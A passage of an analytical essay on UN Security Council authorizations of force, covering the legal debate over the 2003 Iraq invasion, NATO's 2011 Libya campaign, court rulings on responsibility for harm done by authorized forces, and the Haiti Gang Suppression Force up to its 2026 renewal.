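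Lobel and Ratner also describe two provisions in the first American drafts that other Council members rejected. The draft of Resolution 686 would have affirmed a right to "resume offensive combat operations" if Iraq disobeyed, and the draft of Resolution 687 would have let the coalition use all necessary means to guarantee Kuwait's border. India then told the Council that, according to the sponsors, the Council would meet to decide what to do if Iraq violated the border. If states could not use force on their own even to protect the border, it is hard to believe that the Council meant to let them do so over weapons inspections.

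*Remaining Valid*, a 2007 law review article by Fry, argues that the permission to use force was to last until Iraq met the demands of Resolution 686, that Iraq never fully did, and that no later resolution expressly ended the permission. On this reading, the authorization did not need to be revived because it had never stopped. Iraq had indeed failed to account for all the missing Kuwaitis. But Resolution 686 did not require weapons inspections, so an authorization that survived to secure its demands would at most cover force to recover prisoners and property, which was not the purpose of the 2003 invasion. Fry's reading also requires the formal ceasefire of April 1991 to have left the coalition legally free to attack the next day.

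The Iraq Inquiry's *Advice on the Legal Basis for Military Action* shows that Britain and the United States disagreed about who decides that a breach has ended the ceasefire. Britain had always held that the Council must decide, because it had set the conditions, and the UN's Legal Counsel had taken the same view in 1992. The United States held that a breach was an objective fact that any state could assess. Goldsmith knew of no other government that agreed with the Americans. The British view is more convincing, because under the American view any of the UN's 191 members could have restarted a war that the Council had ended.

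Resolution 1441 partly met this objection, because the Council had now declared a material breach. The remaining question was whether the Council also had to decide that Iraq had missed its final opportunity. On a narrow reading it did not. Head of Legal, a British legal blog, defends Goldsmith by arguing that the text provides only for further consideration, not a further decision. The negotiators' refusal to write "decide" supports this. But the word "assessment" must mean something, and Goldsmith himself saw that if a discussion was enough, "military action could proceed regardless" even if most of the Council opposed it. He added that, apart from a couple of telegrams, Britain had little evidence that France had accepted the American reading.

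Lobel and Ratner, writing before Resolution 1441, proposed that when Council members have left a text vague because they disagree, lawyers should prefer the reading that permits less force, since the Charter bans force unless an exception applies. This rule is the best answer to the revival argument. The United States and Britain won a unanimous vote for Resolution 1441 by promising that it contained no automatic trigger, so they could not fairly use that vote as proof that members had consented to war.

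### How Britain settled the question

In November 2002 Goldsmith told the Prime Minister's office that he was "not at all optimistic" about acting without a second resolution. He heard the American arguments in Washington in February 2003, and on 7 March he advised Tony Blair that "a reasonable case" could be made for revival. He warned that a court might well disagree and said that a second resolution was the safest course. He also said that Britain would need "hard evidence" of Iraqi non-compliance, and that the inspectors' views on this would be highly significant. He advised that removing Saddam Hussein could be lawful if it was a necessary and proportionate means of disarming Iraq, but that it could not be the aim of military action.

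Britain, Spain and the United States proposed a revised second resolution that same day. Under the draft, Iraq would have missed its final opportunity unless the Council concluded by 17 March that it was cooperating fully. That conclusion would have needed nine votes and no veto, so the United States or Britain could have blocked it and secured a finding of failure even if a majority thought Iraq was cooperating.

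The sponsors never put the draft to a vote. Jack Straw, the foreign secretary, told Parliament that France had made consensus impossible by announcing that it would veto any ultimatum. The Inquiry found, however, that by 12 March Straw and Blair had concluded that they had no chance of winning a majority. French opposition made a majority harder to win, but the threatened veto was not the only reason the draft failed.

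Admiral Boyce, the head of the armed forces, and a senior lawyer acting for the civil service asked for a plain answer on whether war would be lawful. On 13 March Goldsmith decided that the "better view" was that it would be. His office asked for confirmation that, in the Prime Minister's view, Iraq had committed further material breaches. A private secretary replied on 15 March that this was Blair's "unequivocal view". Nine days earlier Blair had told the Cabinet that it was for the Security Council to determine whether Iraq was cooperating fully. Britain still officially rejected the American position that each state could judge for itself whether Iraq was in breach, but in practice Blair had made that judgment himself.

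The Inquiry could not establish what evidence Blair had relied on, and the letters did not mention the inspectors' views. It criticized ministers for not giving the Cabinet the advice of 7 March, which set out arguments on both sides. It did not rule on whether the war was legal. Chilcot said only a properly constituted and internationally recognized court could resolve that, according to Scottish Legal News' *Iraq Inquiry*. But the Inquiry found the way the government reached its legal conclusion "far from satisfactory". A Dutch commission of inquiry concluded in 2010 that Resolution 1441 had not authorized the invasion. Bindman's *Tony Blair and the Iraq war* recounts that Elizabeth Wilmshurst, the Foreign Office's deputy legal adviser, had resigned over the decision in March 2003.

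The invasion began on 20 March with about 173,000 troops, nearly all American or British. American investigators later found no stockpiles of the banned weapons. The Council never approved the invasion, but in May it recognized the United States and Britain as occupying powers, and in October it authorized a multinational force under American command. In 2004 the Council set an end date for the force and allowed Iraq's new government to ask the troops to leave sooner, limits that Resolution 678 had lacked.

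### Resolution 1973 on Libya

In February 2011 protests against Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's ruler since 1969, became an armed revolt based in the eastern city of Benghazi. The Council imposed an arms embargo and referred Libya to the International Criminal Court. On 12 March the Arab League asked for a no-fly zone. By then Gaddafi's forces were retaking rebel towns. On 17 March, as they neared Benghazi, he promised to show no mercy to those who resisted.

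The Council adopted Resolution 1973 that evening by ten votes to none, with Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstaining. The resolution demanded a ceasefire and banned flights over Libya. It authorized states to take "all necessary measures" to protect "civilians and civilian populated areas under threat of attack", but ruled out "a foreign occupation force of any form". States could act alone or through regional organizations once they had notified the Secretary-General, and had to tell him immediately what they were doing. He was to report to the Council within seven days and then every month.

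Resolution 1973 on Libya was tighter than Resolution 678. It had a specific purpose, ruled out a foreign occupation force and set a reporting schedule. But it had no end date, and it did not specify who would judge when civilians were safe or whether states could protect them by helping the rebels win.

Within a day of the vote, Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, complained that the sponsors had not answered questions about how they would enforce the no-fly zone and what limits would apply to the use of force. China said much the same. Both abstained and let the resolution pass, partly because the Arab League had asked for it and a massacre in Benghazi would have been hard to explain afterwards. Their abstentions show reluctance, but the breadth of the mandate was not hidden from them.

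### From Benghazi to Tripoli

French aircraft attacked Gaddafi's forces outside Benghazi on 19 March, and American and British missiles struck air defences across the country. The United States commanded the first phase. By 31 March NATO had taken over the whole operation. A Canadian general, Charles Bouchard, commanded it, and NATO's governments gave political direction from Brussels. The Security Council had no place in this chain of command. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, Jordan and Sweden also took part. Germany, a NATO member that had abstained in the Council, stayed out of the fighting. France and Britain flew a large share of the strikes but depended on American refuelling and surveillance.

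Benghazi was safe within about a day, but the campaign went on for seven months. In April NATO's foreign ministers set three conditions for ending it: Gaddafi's forces had to stop attacking civilians, withdraw to their bases and allow humanitarian aid through. The same week US President Barack Obama, British Prime Minister David Cameron and French President Nicolas Sarkozy wrote that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force, but that they could not imagine a future for Libya with him in power. Gaddafi accepted an African Union peace plan on 10 April. The rebels rejected it because it did not require him to leave, and NATO kept bombing. France dropped weapons to rebels in the western mountains, and Qatar later admitted that it had sent hundreds of soldiers. Tripoli fell in August. On 20 October NATO aircraft struck a convoy carrying Gaddafi out of the besieged city of Sirte, and rebels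 captured and killed him.

NATO defended the campaign throughout as civilian protection. Gaddafi's forces had announced ceasefires and broken them, and they shelled the city of Misrata for weeks. The argument was that if a government is the threat, protecting civilians means destroying its ability to attack them, including its command headquarters. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon said in December 2011 that NATO had stayed within its mandate.

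This defence is fairly persuasive for the spring of 2011, but the siege of Sirte is harder to explain. The rebels were besieging the city and many residents supported Gaddafi, so a force protecting civilians on both sides would have had reason to restrain the attackers. NATO kept bombing the defenders. The political scientist Alan Kuperman made this point in a 2013 article and argued that the intervention made the war about six times longer and at least seven times deadlier. Those estimates assume that Gaddafi would otherwise have won quickly and without mass reprisals, which nobody can know.

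In 2016 the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee examined Britain's part in the Libya intervention. It found that the government had overstated the threat to civilians and had failed to see that the rebels included a significant Islamist element. It noted that the coalition had secured Benghazi in less than 24 hours and could then have tried political means. The committee concluded that by the summer of 2011 a limited intervention had drifted into an "opportunist policy of regime change", with no plan for what would follow. Lord Richards, who had headed the armed forces, told the committee that the aim of protecting civilians had "morphed almost ineluctably" into regime change.

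The committee also cited an American email reporting that French intelligence officers had listed Sarkozy's motives as Libyan oil, French influence in North Africa and his standing at home. This account is second-hand and came through an unofficial adviser to the American secretary of state, so it does not prove much. The Foreign Office replied to the committee that Gaddafi had been unpredictable and had both the means and the motive to carry out his threats. That is a reasonable defence of the decision to intervene, but it does not explain why the campaign continued until Gaddafi's government fell.

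### Brazil's "responsibility while protecting"

In 2005 world leaders accepted a "responsibility to protect": when a state manifestly fails to protect its people from genocide and similar crimes, other states should be ready to act through the Council. Brazil, which had abstained on Resolution 1973, thought the campaign had discredited this idea. In November 2011 it circulated a paper on "responsibility while protecting", a set of duties for states that use force to protect others.

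Brazil wanted states to exhaust peaceful means before using force. It said the Council should limit the legal scope, operations and duration of each authorization, and that force should not cause more harm than the Council had authorized it to prevent. Brazil also proposed better procedures for the Council to monitor how states interpreted and applied its resolutions, and said the Council should hold those states accountable.

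Western governments objected mainly to the demand to exhaust peaceful means, because a government could kill many people while diplomats tried each one. Brazil accepted some of this criticism in early 2012 and said it was not asking for a fixed timetable. The monitoring proposal was more useful and met less open opposition, but Brazil never worked out who would do the monitoring or what would happen if they found a violation. Brazil had already left the Council at the end of 2011, and its interest faded after a change of foreign minister in 2013. Any binding version would have needed the votes of the states it was meant to restrain, and the Council adopted nothing.

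### Libya and the vetoes on Syria

Russia and China vetoed a draft resolution on Syria's repression of protesters on 4 October 2011, while the war in Libya was still going on. Churkin told the Council that it could not consider Syria separately from the Libyan experience. Brazil, India and South Africa abstained. South Africa had voted for Resolution 1973 and afterwards accused NATO of abusing it. From this, many diplomats concluded that Syrians had lost the Council's protection because of NATO's campaign.

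The next draft resolution on Syria, put to a vote on 4 February 2012, stated that nothing in it authorized force, which should have removed the fear of another Libya. India and South Africa now voted in favor, and the draft won thirteen votes, but Russia and China again used their vetoes. If resentment over Libya had been the main reason for the vetoes, Russia should have supported this draft too.

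Russia had reasons besides Libya to block Council action on Syria, an old ally that bought Russian weapons and hosted a Russian naval facility. Russia and China had also jointly vetoed drafts on repression in Myanmar in 2007 and Zimbabwe in 2008, before NATO's campaign in Libya. And the Council kept authorizing force elsewhere, as in Mali in 2012 and the Central African Republic in 2013, where the governments wanted help.

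Libya probably hardened Russia's position on Syria, though Russia would very likely have protected the Syrian government anyway. Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, had publicly attacked Resolution 1973, and the outcome in Libya strengthened those in Russia who thought the abstention was a mistake. It also gave Russia and China a respectable argument, and lost the Western powers some votes in October 2011. China had fewer interests in Syria than Russia did, so the Libyan precedent may explain more of China's conduct.

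### What tighter drafting could have changed

An end date in Resolution 678 would have ruled out the later argument that its authorization to use force had revived. If Resolution 1973 had included one, Russia and China could have voted on whether to continue the Libyan campaign once Benghazi was safe. NATO's governments evidently saw the value of such votes, since they approved the operation for 90 days at a time and renewed it in June and September. The Council ended the mandate only on 31 October, after Gaddafi was dead and the governments leading the campaign were ready to stop.

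The wording of the resolutions would have mattered less to the United States. It patrolled the no-fly zones over Iraq without authorization, and in 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo without authorization. In March 2003 the American defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, said that the United States could invade Iraq without British troops if necessary. If Resolution 678 had expired in 1991, American lawyers would have looked for another legal argument for the invasion. In Libya, governments that had recognized the rebels as the country's rightful rulers could have claimed to be fighting at the rebels' invitation.

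A precise mandate can leave a strong state with fewer partners even when it cannot stop that state from fighting, because allies are easier to restrain. Boyce wanted a clear legal answer before he sent British forces into Iraq, and Goldsmith could give one only because a 1990 resolution was still available. Without it, the British government would have had great difficulty taking part.

Power also shapes the wording of resolutions. In 2002 the United States would not accept a text that required a second Council decision, and France and Russia settled for ambiguity because the alternative might have been a war with no inspections. Russia and China obtained tighter wording in cases where the balance of interests was different. When the Council imposed sanctions on North Korea and Iran in 2006, they insisted that the resolutions cite Article 41, which covers only measures short of force. In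 2013, when Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons, Russia secured a text that required another Council vote before any punishment for non-compliance.

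## Who is legally responsible for harm done by an authorized force

Suppose a soldier in a Council-authorized coalition fires at a car approaching a checkpoint and wounds the driver, a civilian. The soldier comes from a small contributing state and serves under a general from the lead state. The driver usually cannot sue in her own country's courts, because foreign troops normally have immunity there. She first has to establish which state or organization the shooting legally belongs to, a question lawyers call attribution. That state or organization is responsible if the shooting broke international law. She then needs a court or claims office that will hear her claim.

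### Claims against the United Nations

The UN has accepted since its first peacekeeping operations that it is liable for damage its own forces cause on duty. Boutros-Ghali explained the limits in the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General* (1996), after claims had multiplied in Somalia and the former Yugoslavia. The UN is liable for harm done in combat only if it has exclusive command and control. If states run a Chapter VII operation under national command, responsibility "is vested in the State or States conducting the operation". On this view, the UN owes no compensation to people harmed in such operations, including the families of those killed in the Amiriyah shelter in 1991.

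Some operations combine troops under UN command with troops under national command. In Somalia, American Rangers supported UN peacekeepers without joining their force. Boutros-Ghali wrote that responsibility in such cases should follow any formal agreement on command, and that without one it depends on how much effective control each side had. The UN sent claims about the supporting troops in Somalia to their own governments.

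A claim against the UN may not be worth much. Its model agreement with host countries provides for a standing claims commission, with one member from each side and a jointly chosen chair, but as of 1996 the UN had never used one. Boards of the mission's own staff decided claims instead. After the Congo operation of 1960 to 1964, the UN accepted 581 of about 1,400 Belgian claims and settled them for $1.5 million, which it deducted from Belgium's unpaid contributions. It excluded damage from military operations or military necessity. In 2013 the UN refused to consider claims from Haitians over a cholera epidemic that its peacekeepers had brought to the country, and American courts upheld its immunity.

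### The test of effective control

The UN's International Law Commission adopted its articles on the responsibility of international organizations on 3 June 2011, according to the Centre for International Law's *2011 Draft Articles on the Responsibility of International Organizations* (2011). Under Article 7, if a government places a state organ, such as a battalion, at an organization's disposal, the organ's conduct is attributed to the organization if the organization "exercises effective control over that conduct".

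The test for legal responsibility applies to the particular act, not the operation as a whole. After a shooting at a checkpoint, for example, a court would ask who set the rules for opening fire and who could have ordered the soldier to stop. Responsibility for the acts of peacekeepers can be hard to assign, because they take orders from a UN commander while their own governments keep control of discipline and criminal trials. It should be easier to assign for coalition troops, because their governments never place them at the UN's disposal.

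The articles are not a treaty. *The Articles on the Responsibility of International Organisations*, a law journal article, records that the General Assembly merely took note of them in December 2011. Judges can therefore choose another test. The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against states that have joined the European Convention on Human Rights, had already done so in 2007.

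### Behrami and Saramati

On 11 March 2000, eight boys playing in the hills near Mitrovica, in Kosovo, found unexploded cluster bombs that NATO had dropped the year before. One boy threw a bomb in the air. The explosion killed Gadaf Behrami and left his brother blind. A French officer of the NATO-led Kosovo Force admitted that the force had known about the bombs for months but had not treated them as a high priority. The brothers' father complained to a claims office in Kosovo, which passed the case to France. The French office rejected it, saying that mine clearance had been the UN's job since July 1999.

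Ruzhdi Saramati complained about his detention. Kosovo's Supreme Court had released him in June 2001, but in July the force's commander, a Norwegian general, had him arrested as a security threat. That general and his French successor kept him in custody for six months. The trial court said it could not free him because his detention was entirely the force's responsibility.

The European Court of Human Rights decided both complaints together in *Behrami and Behrami v. France and Saramati v. France, Germany and Norway* (2007). It found that supervising mine clearance had been the task of the UN's civil administration in Kosovo, so the failure to clear the bombs was attributable to the UN. Detention was the task of the NATO-led force, so the court asked whether the Security Council had kept "ultimate authority and control" and delegated only operational command.

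The European Court of Human Rights concluded that the Security Council had kept ultimate authority and control over the NATO-led force in Kosovo, for five reasons. The Charter allowed the Council to delegate to states and organizations, the power was delegable, the Council had delegated it explicitly and in advance, the mandate was precise enough, and the Council required reports. The judges acknowledged that one permanent member could veto an end to the mandate, but did not think this alone meant the Council had lost control. They added that contributing states could keep control of discipline without undermining NATO's command. Saramati's detention was therefore attributable to the UN.

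The UN has not joined the Convention, so the court could not hear a case against it. The judges also declined to examine what France and Norway had done. They reasoned that reviewing states' conduct in such missions, including voluntary acts such as sending troops, would interfere with the UN's central task of keeping the peace. By a majority, they declared the complaints inadmissible, so neither Saramati nor the Behramis got a ruling on whether anyone had violated their rights.

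### Criticism of the decision

The main objection is that the court used the wrong test. "Ultimate authority and control" tests whether the Council validly delegated its powers, and the court's first four reasons concern that delegation. Only the reporting requirement has much to do with supervision, and it did not enable anyone at the UN to release Saramati. In its commentary on Article 7, the International Law Commission later observed that operational control matters more than ultimate control, since ultimate control hardly implies any part in the act itself.

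The European Court of Human Rights attributed the detention to the UN, but the UN denied commanding the soldiers. It had told the court that no hierarchy or accountability linked the civil administration to the NATO-led force. In 2008 the Secretary-General wrote that the UN's responsibility in Kosovo extended only as far as its effective operational control.

The decision also assumed that an act can be attributed to the UN or to a state, but not to both. Two human rights groups, Liberty and JUSTICE, later argued before the same court that it can be attributed to both. They partly blamed the way the lawyers had presented the case, since the applicants had named the NATO-led force as the responsible body and the judges never considered whether the states had effective control in their own right.

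The court could have considered whether a Norwegian or French general had detained a man unlawfully without interfering with the Security Council. The judges did have some reason to be cautious, since a European court should not decide how the Council runs a mission, and governments might send fewer troops if every arrest could lead to a lawsuit in Strasbourg.

### Al-Jedda and the partial retreat

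Hilal Al-Jedda, a dual Iraqi and British national, was visiting Iraq in October 2004 when American soldiers arrested him in Baghdad. Britain held him in a military prison in Basra for more than three years without charge, on the basis of secret intelligence that he had helped plan bombings. The lower British courts heard his case on the assumption that Britain was responsible. After the Strasbourg ruling on Kosovo, the government argued for the first time that the UN was responsible for the detention.

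The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected by four votes to one the argument that the UN, rather than Britain, was responsible for Al-Jedda's detention. Lord Bingham said it is "one thing to receive reports, another to exercise effective command and control". Lord Brown found the phrase "ultimate authority and control" somewhat elusive. Al-Jedda still lost, because the Lords thought Britain's duties under the Council's resolution overrode his right to liberty.

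Al-Jedda won at the European Court of Human Rights in *Al-Jedda v. the United Kingdom* (2011), five weeks after the Commission adopted Article 7. The judges unanimously attributed the detention to Britain. They noted that the United States and Britain had set up the command structure when they invaded Iraq, and that the Council had not changed it when it authorized the force in October 2003. UN officials had repeatedly protested the detentions, which made them hard to see as acts of the UN. The court concluded that the Council had "neither effective control nor ultimate authority and control" over the troops. A British officer had decided to hold Al-Jedda in a prison that only British forces controlled.

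Britain also relied on Article 103 of the Charter, which puts states' duties to the UN above their duties under other treaties. The judges replied that the Council had permitted Britain to take security measures but had not required it to detain people indefinitely. They presumed that the Council does not intend states to violate human rights unless it says so clearly. By sixteen votes to one, they found that Britain had violated Al-Jedda's right to liberty and awarded him €25,000.

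The European Court of Human Rights did not overrule its decision on Kosovo. It applied both tests and explained the different result by the UN's different role in the two countries. This is not very convincing. As Britain pointed out to the court, the Council had required the force in Iraq to report quarterly and had set a review after a year and an expiry date, whereas the mandate in Kosovo had no fixed end. Lord Rodger, who dissented in the Lords, saw no relevant legal difference between the two forces. He was probably right, but the more natural conclusion is that the court had misjudged Kosovo, not that Britain should have escaped responsibility in Iraq.

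The British government had warned that a ruling against it would deter states from contributing to authorized forces. There were then seven such forces, not counting UN peacekeepers. Al-Jedda answered that Britain had managed without this argument until 2007. Governments have continued to send troops since the ruling, though nobody can count how many they have withheld.

### The lead state or the soldier's state

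In April 2004 an Iraqi, Azhar Sabah Jaloud, died when a Dutch lieutenant opened fire on his car at a checkpoint. The Dutch battalion served under a British general, and the Netherlands argued that Britain and the United States, as the occupying powers, had authority there. In 2014 the European Court of Human Rights held that the Netherlands had kept its authority over the checkpoint even though its troops served under a British commander. The court did not rule on whether the shooting was lawful, but it found the Dutch investigation inadequate.

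The driver's best claim will therefore usually be against the soldier's own state. The lead state may share responsibility if it ordered the unlawful act, but not merely because it had general command of the operation. The courts that can judge its partners may also lack jurisdiction over it. The United States is not a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, and American law bars most claims for harm American forces cause abroad or in combat. Saddam Hussein sued 21 European governments over his capture and detention because their countries belonged to the coalition. The European Court of Human Rights rejected the case in 2006 because American troops had held him and he could not show what part any of those governments had played.

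An act can also be attributed to both a state and the UN. In 2013 the Dutch Supreme Court applied Article 7 to the deaths of three men whom Dutch peacekeepers had sent out of their compound at Srebrenica. The court held the Netherlands responsible because the Dutch state had effective control over the decision to send the men out, and said that the UN might have had effective control too.

### The limits of jurisdiction

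Even if an act is attributable to a state, the European Court of Human Rights will hear the case only if the victim was within that state's "jurisdiction". People held in a foreign army's prison are within it, but this is less certain for people the army bombs from the air. In 2001 the court refused to hear a case about a NATO air strike on Belgrade because it considered jurisdiction "essentially territorial", according to *Redefining Jurisdiction and State Responsibility in Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*.

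The European Court of Human Rights took a broader view in July 2025, in the case that Khachatryan (2025) analyses in *The Judgment in Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*. According to Blackstone Chambers, it held that Russia had exercised authority and control over people affected by its attacks across Ukraine. But in October 2025, in *Storimans-Verhulst and Others v. Russia* (2025), the court kept its older approach to the 2008 war in Georgia. A photojournalist had died during the five days of active fighting, and the court held Russia responsible only for failing to investigate. In the Ukraine case, the court had stressed the exceptional scale of the violence, so a family hit by a single coalition air strike cannot be confident of a hearing.

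In *Abdulaal Naser and Others v. Denmark* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in a case about Danish soldiers serving in an authorized force. Twenty-one Iraqis said that the soldiers had mistreated them, or watched others do so, during a search operation near Basra in November 2004. The court accepted the Danish courts' findings that Iraqi forces had run the operation and that the Danes had guarded the outer perimeter, and it concluded that the men had therefore not been within Denmark's jurisdiction. In practice, a contributing state can avoid responsibility by leaving arrests to local forces, even if it knows that they often abuse prisoners.

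### Courts, courts-martial and payments

The same Iraqis had briefly won in Denmark, where a high court in 2018 gave seventeen of them 30,000 kroner each, about €4,000. It found that Iraqi police had mistreated the seventeen after the operation and that the Danish forces should have known of the risk. The court cleared the soldiers themselves of abuse. It gave little weight to the men's accounts of the operation, partly because one of them had admitted encouraging false claims against British troops. Denmark's Supreme Court then rejected the claims for lack of jurisdiction, according to the Council of Europe's *Case Law of the European Court of Human Rights* (2026). Danish military prosecutors looked into the operation, or the wider handling of prisoners, three times between 2010 and 2016 and brought no charges.

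Victims have done better in the Netherlands. In 2007 Dutch forces in the Council-authorized, NATO-led operation in Afghanistan bombed a compound near Chora and killed some 20 civilians. Quell reported in *Court rules Dutch state liable for 2007 Afghan bombing* that four survivors sued and won compensation. More than fifteen years after the attack, the government decided not to appeal, according to Just Security's *Dutch Court, Applying IHL, Delivers Civil Judgment for Victims*.

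Military courts can punish soldiers, but punishment does not by itself compensate anyone. In March 1993, Canadian soldiers in the American-led coalition in Somalia tortured and killed a teenager, Shidane Arone. A Canadian court-martial sentenced one of them to five years in prison for manslaughter and torture, and Canada later disbanded their regiment. The case was unusually clear because the soldiers had photographed the abuse. Mistakes in combat seldom lead to a conviction, since the laws of war do not make every civilian death a crime.

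Governments often prefer to pay without admitting fault. In Iraq and Afghanistan the United States usually gave families no more than $2,500 for a death. Germany paid $5,000 to each of about a hundred families after a German colonel ordered an air strike near Kunduz in 2009, but German courts rejected their claims for damages. Such payments are quick and require no proof of wrongdoing, but the government decides who gets them and how much they get.

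### Whether authorization creates the gap

Council authorization does not normally change who a soldier's acts are legally attributed to, though it can affect whether those acts were wrongful. In 2017, for example, the British Supreme Court held that the Council's resolutions had given British troops in Afghanistan and Iraq a power to detain people for compelling security reasons. In the Kosovo cases, however, authorization left a gap in accountability, because it moved responsibility from states that the European Court of Human Rights could judge to the UN, over which the court had no jurisdiction. That result has become less likely since Al-Jedda, though the court could still reach it for a force with close ties to a UN mission.

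Much of the remaining gap exists even when the Council has not authorized the coalition. In 2015, Dutch aircraft in an American-led coalition without Council authorization bombed Hawija in Iraq. At least 85 people died, according to PAX's *Court orders the Netherlands to provide more evidence in Hawija case*. Just Security recounts that a Dutch commission partly blamed poor American intelligence that the Dutch could not check. The Dutch government apologized in January 2026, but compensation was still in dispute in April, according to headlines collected on NL Times' *Hawija* page. In March it also apologized and offered compensation for a strike in Mosul that had killed seven civilians, again after faulty American intelligence, according to Prakken d'Oliveira's *Investigation, apologies and compensation for the bombing of university staff in Mosul*, an account by the families' lawyers. In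 both cases the survivors turned to the Netherlands, although part of the error was American.

A victim's chances of compensation therefore depend largely on the nationality of the soldier or pilot, which she may not know. The Council could reduce this inequality by requiring every contributing state to run a claims office and publish which of its forces took part in each operation. It required neither when it authorized the forces for Korea, Kuwait, Kosovo and Iraq.

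## The forces authorized for Haiti and Gaza, 2023 to 2026

When the Council authorized a new force for Haiti in September 2025, it asked the participating states to investigate abuses by their own troops and report them publicly. It had made no similar request in Korea or Kuwait. The Haiti force and the Gaza force, which the Council authorized seven weeks later, both have end dates. But the Council let a body outside the UN direct each force, and the United States has a leading part in both bodies.

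### The Kenyan-led mission in Haiti

UN peacekeepers served in Haiti from 2004 to 2017, according to the United Nations (2026). After they left, gangs grew much stronger, and in October 2022 the Haitian government asked for foreign help. It took a year to find a country willing to lead a force. Kenya volunteered, and on 2 October 2023 the Council adopted Resolution 2699, with China and Russia abstaining. Acting under Chapter VII, the Council authorized a Multinational Security Support mission for twelve months. The participating states could "take all necessary measures" to help the Haitian police restore security and prepare for elections.

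The mission depended on voluntary contributions and never reached half of its planned 2,500 officers. By 2025 gangs had overrun most of the capital, Port-au-Prince, and nearly 1.3 million people had fled their homes, according to Security Council Report's *Haiti* (2025).

The United States had led the coalitions in Korea and Kuwait with its own army, but Kenya needed other governments' money and equipment to lead the mission in Haiti. This gave the United States, the main donor, power over a mission it did not command. On 24 September 2025, shortly before the Council voted on a replacement force, the American chargé d'affaires in Haiti, Henry Wooster, said that American support for the Kenyan-led mission would expire at the end of December. Council members who doubted the new force could no longer assume that the old one would survive if they rejected it.

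### The Gang Suppression Force

The United States and Panama drafted the new resolution. China and Russia wanted to know who would supply the troops, who would command them, when they could open fire and what they would cost. They proposed extending the Kenyan-led mission until 2 January 2026 to allow more time, but no other member took this up. Security Council Report noted on the day of the vote that the drafters had apparently still not answered several of these questions.

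The Council adopted Resolution 2793 on 30 September 2025 by twelve votes to none, with China, Pakistan and Russia abstaining. It turned the Kenyan-led mission into a Gang Suppression Force of up to 5,550 people for an initial twelve months. The old mandate was due to expire two days later. Expiry dates usually help an operation's opponents, but this one also put pressure on China and Russia, because a veto would have left Haiti with no authorized force and made them responsible for that outcome.

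Seven governments direct the force: the Bahamas, Canada, El Salvador, Guatemala, Jamaica, Kenya and the United States. They call themselves a standing group of partners. In Resolution 2793 the Council welcomed the group and noted the group's intention to choose both the force commander and a special representative. The Council kept no right to approve or dismiss either one. The special representative has the same title as many UN envoys but does not work for the UN. IANS's *UN Security Council extends mandate of Haiti Gang Suppression Force* (2026) identifies Jack Christofides as the special representative.

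Many of the troops come from countries outside the group of seven partners. Chad has promised 1,500 soldiers, and a new contingent arrived on 17 September 2026, according to Alwihda Info's *Haïti : un nouveau contingent militaire tchadien en renfort face aux gangs* (2026). That month the American representative paid tribute in the Council to personnel from Chad, El Salvador, Guatemala, Jamaica, Mongolia and Sri Lanka. Chad, Mongolia and Sri Lanka were not among the seven partners, and he did not name two of the partners, Canada and the United States, as contributors. Influence over this force seems to come more from money, equipment and diplomacy than from troops, unlike in Korea. Unless the partners have since widened their group, Chad has no formal say in choosing the officer who commands its soldiers.

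Under the text adopted by the UN Security Council (2025), voluntary contributions pay for personnel. A new UN Support Office, which all UN members finance through their compulsory contributions, supplies food, fuel, water, accommodation and medical help, and reimburses contributors for equipment, including weapons. The United States called this arrangement "true burden-sharing". According to the United Nations' *Security Council Authorizes Transition of Multinational Security Support Mission in Haiti* (2025), China's delegate replied that the country now asking others to share the burden had forgotten its earlier promises and owed $800 million in peacekeeping contributions.

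UN funding may give the UN more influence over the force than the formal chain of command does. The Support Office must follow a UN policy that makes support for non-UN forces conditional on their respect for human rights. The Secretary-General could therefore threaten to reduce supplies if the force committed serious abuses and did nothing about them. Earlier Secretaries-General had no such leverage over the UN Command in Korea or the 1991 coalition. The threat would be hard to carry out, though, because cutting off food and fuel would endanger the troops and might help the gangs.

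### Human rights and the force's tasks

The Kenyan-led mission supported the Haitian police. The Gang Suppression Force can also act independently to "neutralize, isolate, and deter" gangs, and can arrest and detain people. Denmark warned that the Council rarely uses the word "neutralize". The UN estimates that between 30 and 50 percent of gang members are children, so the force's soldiers are likely to fight child recruits.

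Elected members obtained several safeguards during the negotiations. The participating states must comply strictly with international law, deploy advisers on protecting women and children, and set up a "robust compliance mechanism" to investigate and publicly report abuses. These states would still investigate their own personnel, and the Council did not create a claims office or promise compensation. According to Security Council Report, the United States repeatedly added the words "as applicable" to references to international law. It also rejected a request from Algeria, Guyana, Sierra Leone and Somalia to make the authorization conditional on continued consultation with Haiti's government on all relevant aspects of the mandate, pointing out that Haiti had endorsed the draft.

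Haiti supported the force, and its delegate called the vote "a decisive turning point", so it is hard to describe the force simply as an American project. Russia's delegate feared that Washington might connect the force with its military campaign off Venezuela. The resolution does not mention Venezuela, but it allows the force to help Haiti combat arms trafficking and control its sea borders.

### Legal status and the renewal of September 2026

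In January 2026 the force still had no timeline for deployment, according to the Associated Press' *UN criticizes Haiti for lack of progress on a political transition* (2026).

On 27 July 2026 the force signed an agreement with Haiti confirming the force's legal personality, which means it can make contracts and hold rights and duties in its own name. Other arrangements protect its personnel while they work. The Council later encouraged all members to recognize this status and grant the immunities the force needs, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council extends mandate of Haiti Gang Suppression Force* (2026).

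A multinational force needs some of this to rent buildings and import supplies. But it could also give an injured Haitian another defendant that no court can judge. A contributing state might argue that the force, not the state's own soldiers, was responsible for a wrongful arrest. That argument should fail under the effective control test if the state's own officers gave the orders.

On 29 September 2026, the Council extended the mandate to 31 March 2027 in Resolution 2829, again by twelve votes with China, Pakistan and Russia abstaining. It asked the Secretary-General to report every six months on progress towards the goals set in 2025. According to HaitiLibre's *Renewal of the GSF mandate and reactions at the Security Council*, Colombia said the extension would let members consider adjustments in March, when they would know more about how the force was performing.

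In March the Council could lower the troop ceiling, take away the power to detain, demand fuller reports or ask for a say over the commander. China or Russia could insist on such changes by threatening to veto a renewal, but so far neither has done so. The Council has made only one large change at a renewal, in 2025, when it gave the force more troops and wider powers. Frequent votes may improve the Council's control, but they may also make soldiers harder to find, because six months is a short time for a country such as Chad to plan a deployment across the Atlantic.

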